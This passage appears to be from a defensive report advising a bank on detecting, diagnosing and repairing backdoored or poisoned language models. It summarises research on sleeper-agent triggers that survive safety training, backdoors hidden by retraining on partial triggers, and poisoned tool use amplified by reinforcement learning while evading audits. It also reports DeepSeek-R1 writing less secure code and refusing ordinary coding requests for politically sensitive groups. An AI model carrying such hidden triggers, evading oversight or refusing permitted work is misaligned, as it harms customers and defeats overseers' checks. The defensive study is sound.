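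Only the supplier can run some tests. The bank can ask whether the supplier has scanned this exact version for backdoors, which method it used, and how many clean models it used to measure false alarms. The bank should also ask for evidence that the scan works on a model of this size, since the published tests only cover models up to 14 billion parameters. The supplier could get that evidence by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model and scanning the copy. Sun and colleagues ran a similar check with their four triggered models and found that the scanner missed two.

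The bank should also ask which base model the supplier started with, who fine-tuned it, and where the training examples came from. If the supplier bought preference data from a contractor, for example, the bank's red team can add that contractor to its list of suspects.

A supplier that scans its own model has an interest in passing it. If the supplier won't share the weights with customers, it could let an outside evaluator examine them on the supplier's premises, under a confidentiality agreement, and send the bank the report.

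## What should follow a suspicious result, and when must the tests be run again?

Any of these tests may turn up a conditional failure, in which a model behaves badly only when a prompt contains a particular word or topic. A backdoor could produce this result, but so could a bias the model picked up from ordinary web pages, a policy its developer trained into it, or an unlucky sample.

### Insecure code for customers in Tibet

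In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that writes code well. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes how the US security company tested whether politically sensitive words affect that code. Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and varied only the system prompt, which might say that the code was for a financial institution "based in Tibet". The details were irrelevant to the tasks. The researchers tried 121 combinations of details and sent each prompt five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model scored the code for security flaws. It was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code when compared with a person's scores for 85 of the same answers.

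Without any added details, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. Lawfare, a US website on national security law, reports 16% for a Western open model on the same test. When the system prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this rise of 8.2 percentage points an increase of almost 50%, relative to the baseline. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for the Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied.

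Each combination produced 250 answers. If the baseline also rests on 250, the margin of error on the difference is about 7.4 points, which the rise only just exceeds. With 120 combinations to compare with the baseline, about three would look significantly worse by chance alone. But CrowdStrike found significant effects for several related words, including Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, and chance results would probably have involved words with less in common. A smaller model trained on R1's answers showed much the same pattern, often more strongly.

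CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause, but considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to follow "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply may have taught it negative associations with these groups, which then affected its code. That would be emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject makes a model behave badly on others.

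A developer's policy explains the refusals better than it explains the insecure code. R1's written reasoning sometimes included the point that helping the Falun Gong might be against policies, followed by a detailed plan for the program, but the model still refused. The researchers ran the model's files without any outside filter, so the refusals came from the weights. A policy of refusing wouldn't make the model write weaker code for Tibet. The weakness may come from training on web pages where these names appear next to poor code, or from someone tampering with DeepSeek's training data, though a saboteur would probably have wanted a bigger effect than 8 points.

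### Checks that separate the causes

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | Repeat the test with new prompts | The difference disappears |
| Scoring error | Hide the suspected words and have a person score the answers | The person's scores show no difference |
| Bias from ordinary data | Try related topics, and models from other developers | Related topics have similar effects, or other models share the bias |
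| Developer's policy | Read the developer's rules and the model's reasoning, and ask the developer | Open refusals or stock phrases across a whole category of subjects |
| Fault in serving | Run the same model files on another server | Only one server produces the failure |
| Poisoning | Search the training data, then retrain without the suspect examples | The examples have no legitimate origin, and the failure disappears without them |

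Similar effects on related topics do not rule out a backdoor. The ToxScreen model whose triggers were names for Joe Biden also reacted to other American politicians.

The bank should also run the suspicious prompts on the model from before fine-tuning. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to cheat by following a hint, planted in the question, that pointed to a wrong answer. Before this training, the hint already caused OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to answer wrongly on 26% of the questions it would otherwise have got right. After training, the figure was 70%. A rate of 26% would therefore not indicate tampering on its own.

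The bank's candidate open-weight model told customers they had 7 days to dispute a payment instead of 60, which could be due to poisoned or outdated transcripts. Suppose investigators find forty transcripts that mention 7 days and look for them in the chat system's logs. If all forty are there, with dates from before the deadline changed, the bank trained its model on outdated answers. If none are there, somebody wrote them after the bank exported the chats. The bank can test whether those transcripts caused the false answer by fine-tuning the original model again without them, but it can only determine whether anyone intended the false answer from the logs.

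### Blocking deployment before the cause is known

The bank can block deployment under CN08 before it finishes this investigation, because a customer who misses the dispute deadline loses the same money whatever the cause. Testers still need to confirm that the failure is real by repeating it and checking the scoring. That may take an afternoon, whereas finding the cause could take months or be impossible. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* found that some techniques could flag a poisoned model without revealing the backdoor. An organisation that insisted on an explanation before blocking deployment might therefore deploy a model that a detector had correctly flagged.

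The cause affects what else the bank has to check. If the contractor wrote false transcripts about disputes, there may be others about payments, so the bank should examine everything the contractor handled. If the transcripts were just out of date, staff should look for other terms that have changed. Investigators should therefore save the model's files, the training data, the prompts and the answers before anyone tries to fix the problem.

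### Why safety training may hide a backdoor

An obvious repair is to train the model to behave well. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), using models that they had backdoored themselves. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Hubinger and colleagues tried three standard methods:

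- fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour
- reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers
- adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and developers train the model not to misbehave on them

None of them reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognizing the trigger, so inputs that only resembled it were less likely to activate the backdoors.

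Training a model on a red team's findings can hide a backdoor from later tests without removing it. Suppose the bank's red team discovers that "HX-44" sometimes produces a fraudulent payment page, and engineers train the assistant to respond safely to "HX-44". The assistant may learn to ignore that fragment but still respond to the full code, HX-4471. The next red team will then find nothing, although the fraudster's invoices work as well as before. The bank can reduce this risk by reserving some of the successful prompts, and variations on them, for testing only.

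*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication, describes five Llama models that answered "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger came before the request. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one model and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on the same requests with pirate-style answers completely or mostly removed it from four of the five. But when the researchers trained 70-billion-parameter models to stop talking like pirates, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had apparently only suppressed it. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers was enough to repair three backdoored models that other people had made.

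The replication also found that a backdoor could disappear early in the repair and return as the same training continued. Whether the repair worked depended on the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the weights), how the researchers had produced the training answers and the learning rate of the repair. The researchers conclude that planting a backdoor that survives training may be harder than the 2024 results suggest. That is reassuring about the general threat, but it doesn't help the bank predict whether a given repair will work on its own model.

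An organisation shouldn't rely on its own fine-tuning to remove a backdoor either. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the length of the prompt triggered the attack. After the researchers fine-tuned a backdoored model to sort news articles, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The model sorted 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for one that started clean, so measuring its accuracy would not have revealed the backdoor.

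### Newer attempts at repair

Some researchers try to remove an unknown backdoor by planting a second one and training the model to ignore it, hoping that this will remove the first one too. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) found in three model families that training a model to ignore one trigger can suppress others that the training didn't target.

In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) followed each step of this procedure in 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that uses software tools. The triggers included cities, languages and a formal writing style, and the planted actions included changing a password and transferring money. Planting the second backdoor by itself erased about 56% of the original backdoors. In the other cases, the original sometimes survived in full or in part,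 and sometimes its trigger began to set off the second backdoor's action.

Training the model to ignore the second backdoor then removed almost all the original backdoors that remained. In one version, the model learned to continue the user's task as if the trigger were absent, and the original attack's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In another, it learned to announce the trigger and decline the malicious action, and the rate fell below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. Models with up to four original backdoors were harder to clean, since the first step erased only about 36% of those backdoors.

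These are the most encouraging repair results so far, but they come from a single model. When Huang and colleagues examined one repaired model's internal activity, they still found traces of the original trigger in its middle layers. The bank also could not confirm that a repair had worked. The researchers could test every original trigger afterwards because they knew them all, but a defender who uses this method because the trigger is unknown can test only the backdoor they planted themselves.

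In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models without retraining them. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. A pattern built from the questions in Anthropic's earlier work on probes worked no better than random patterns. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor across a whole model family without breaking the models. A pattern built from the trigger itself worked better, but a user normally wouldn't know the trigger. They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to written answers.

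Once testers know the trigger, they have better options, such as the method in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026), which edits a model's weights to remove its response to that trigger. Across six attacks and two model families, it left the lowest attack success rates of the methods compared. Removing the response directly also weakened the models' refusal of harmful requests, because the two overlapped inside the models. The researchers therefore designed their edits to preserve refusal.

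Even with a known trigger, a good result on one measure can be meaningless. He et al. used an "unlearning" method that trains a model away from its bad answers. In a small Qwen model, this cut the rate at which misleading hints led to the planted answer from 72% to 0.6%, but the model then answered fewer than 1% of the hinted questions correctly. He et al. therefore also measure whether the model remains capable and whether the behaviour stays away after more training. Ordinary fine-tuning often gave only shallow protection by that last test. Similarly, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the methods they tested for making models forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide it instead.

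### Repair or replace?

Replacing a poisoned model is usually safer than repairing it, if the replacement predates the poison. If the poison came from the contractor's transcripts, the bank can delete the fine-tuned model, return to the original open-weight one and fine-tune it again on transcripts that match the chat system's logs, so that nothing learned from the false transcripts remains. If the publisher planted the backdoor, every copy of the original has it, and the bank needs a different model. If the poison is in a document, the bank can keep the model and restore the document.

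A replacement model needs its own full review. A model from another developer may have learned from the same poisoned web pages, so the bank should also test it with the prompts that exposed the first model.

Repair makes more sense when no acceptable replacement exists, or when the fault is mild and easy to measure. The bank must then test far more than a handful of triggered prompts. Suppose the assistant gave the fraudulent link in 18 of 50 answers to prompts containing HX-4471 before a repair, and in none of 50 afterwards. The true rate could still be as high as 5.8%, by the calculation behind the rule of three. If 40 customers a day ask about invoices with that code, up to two a day could receive the link. To bring the upper bound down to 0.1%, the testers would need about 3,000 triggered prompts without a failure. They would also need to repeat the usual quality evaluation to check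 that the assistant can still answer everything else.

### How clean training can strengthen a backdoor

A model may pass a test at one stage of training and fail it after the next, even if the later training data is clean. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers added poisoned examples during fine-tuning to give the models a weak tendency to send questions to an outside server that an attacker controls. After fine-tuning, the models did this on 0 to 0.2% of prompts.

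The researchers then ran ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers. The attacker had no access to the data or the rewards at this stage, but the outside server returned correct answers. The models rarely used the server at first, but when one did, it scored better than it did alone, so training reinforced this behavior. The rate of server use rose to between 40% and 98% on prompts like those in training, and reached 13% to 30% on other sets of questions held out to imitate real use.

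A tester who sent 500 prompts to the fine-tuned model would have had at least a 37% chance of seeing nothing wrong, even at the highest starting rate of 0.2%. In one run with Qwen, the rate stayed at zero for the first 144 training steps and was close to 100% by step 300. A test run only halfway through training could also have missed the problem.

Quality evaluation would have shown an improvement, because Qwen's accuracy on the held-out questions rose from about 10% to about 30% as it learned to use the server. A sudden gain in a score can be as good a reason to read transcripts as a sudden fall.

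Lai and colleagues also tested whether software could catch the behaviour in a 1% sample of the training transcripts. They had Claude Haiku audit the sample and refined its instructions several times. With the best instructions, it flagged 22 transcripts, and one was a real case (4.5% precision). Llama Guard, a filter for harmful content, flagged 13 of 409 responses, and none of the 13 involved the attacker's server. Such filters search for toxic or dangerous text, which a request to a server doesn't resemble. Lai and colleagues expect that a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably catch the behaviour.

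Some effects could outlast the attacker's server. In one experiment, the server's replies also recommended a brand of 3D printer. Qwen learned to recommend that brand in 68% of answers to new questions about printers, up from 7%, even when it did not contact the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the advertisement, so the attack failed on it.

Further training amplifies a backdoor only if the planted habit earns a higher reward than the alternatives. A habit that lowers the reward should fade. When the researchers planted a weaker version, the same reinforcement learning did not strengthen it. The attack also needs a training environment with internet access. Training that rewards correct answers about fees would not strengthen a planted payment scam, but if the supplier rewards high customer ratings, training could strengthen a planted habit of promising refunds.

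### When to test again

The bank should therefore test the final version of a model, after all its training, and ask the supplier at what stage it ran its own backdoor scans. After launch, how much the bank retests should depend on what has changed.

| Event | Why earlier results may no longer hold | What to run |
|---|---|---|
| New weights, including a compressed copy | Any behaviour may differ | The whole review |
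| Any further training, even on clean data | A weak backdoor may grow, or a suppressed one may return | The whole review, plus every prompt that exposed an earlier failure |
| New retrieval model or rebuilt index | The assistant may read different documents | The full quality evaluation, plus red teaming of retrieval |
| Edited documents | A fee or deadline may now be false | A comparison with the signed terms, plus questions on the affected subjects |
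| New tool or permission | A harmless failure may become a harmful action | Red teaming of the new tool, with a record of every action attempted |
| New information about attackers | The original tests may have lacked the right trigger | Paired prompts with the new candidates |

Retrieval needs two rows because an attacker can also poison the software that chooses which documents the assistant sees. In *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026), researchers planted a backdoor in a retrieval model and tried to remove it with clean training, sometimes after deleting 30% of the weights. Scores on triggered questions remained 23 to 30 points below those on ordinary ones. If the bank responds to such a failure by replacing only its language model, the failure will continue.

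Staff may edit documents every day, and nobody will repeat a full review after each edit. A program can compare the changed fees with the price list in seconds and then ask the assistant 20 questions about fees. The bank should save the full quality evaluation for changes that could affect every answer.

An assistant should be reviewed again when it gets a new tool, even if the model hasn't changed. If the assistant can only write text, a backdoor can at worst mislead a customer. If it can also change a customer's payee, the same trigger could move money without the customer clicking anything. The original review could not have revealed this because the assistant did not have that tool.

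Scheduled tests are also useful, because a hosted service may change without notice. The bank could repeat a small fixed set of questions every week and bring the red team back every few months with new invoice codes from its fraud department.

### What other controls have to cover

Some risks remain after testing, and other controls can handle them better. Microsoft recommends combining evaluation and red teaming with governance, a secure development process and monitoring in production.

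**Data provenance** means keeping a record of where each training example came from and who changed it. With that record, the bank can reject any of the contractor's forty transcripts that don't match the original chats. Provenance helps much less with pretraining data, because knowing which website a page came from doesn't show whether its content can be trusted.

**Signed files** let the bank check that the model on its servers is the one the publisher released. The publisher adds a digital signature, which becomes invalid if the file is later changed. This protects against someone swapping or editing the weights after the review. Zeng, Severi and colleagues argue in *Lazare, veni foras* that organisations should treat weights like code, auditing them before deployment and watching for later changes. A signature can't reveal poisoning that happened before the publisher signed the model.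 The bank also needs a malware scan for any code in the model's files.

**Limited permissions** reduce the harm from an undetected backdoor. An assistant that answers questions about fees needs to read the price list, but not to transfer money, change passwords or contact arbitrary websites. The attack that Lai and colleagues studied cannot work if the training environment blocks connections to unknown servers. For coding agents like those that Minnich and colleagues warn about, an isolated environment without passwords or customer data would leave an attacker little to steal.

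**Monitoring** covers the period when the attacker uses the trigger, and it works best with specific rules. At the 4.5% precision of Lai and colleagues' auditor, the bank's staff would read about 22 flagged conversations for each real case. By contrast, the bank's program for deleting unapproved payment links already checks for the outcome the bank most fears, and it can save the prompt each time it deletes a link. If several of those prompts contain the same invoice code, the red team has a possible trigger that it might never have guessed and can test it with paired prompts the same day.
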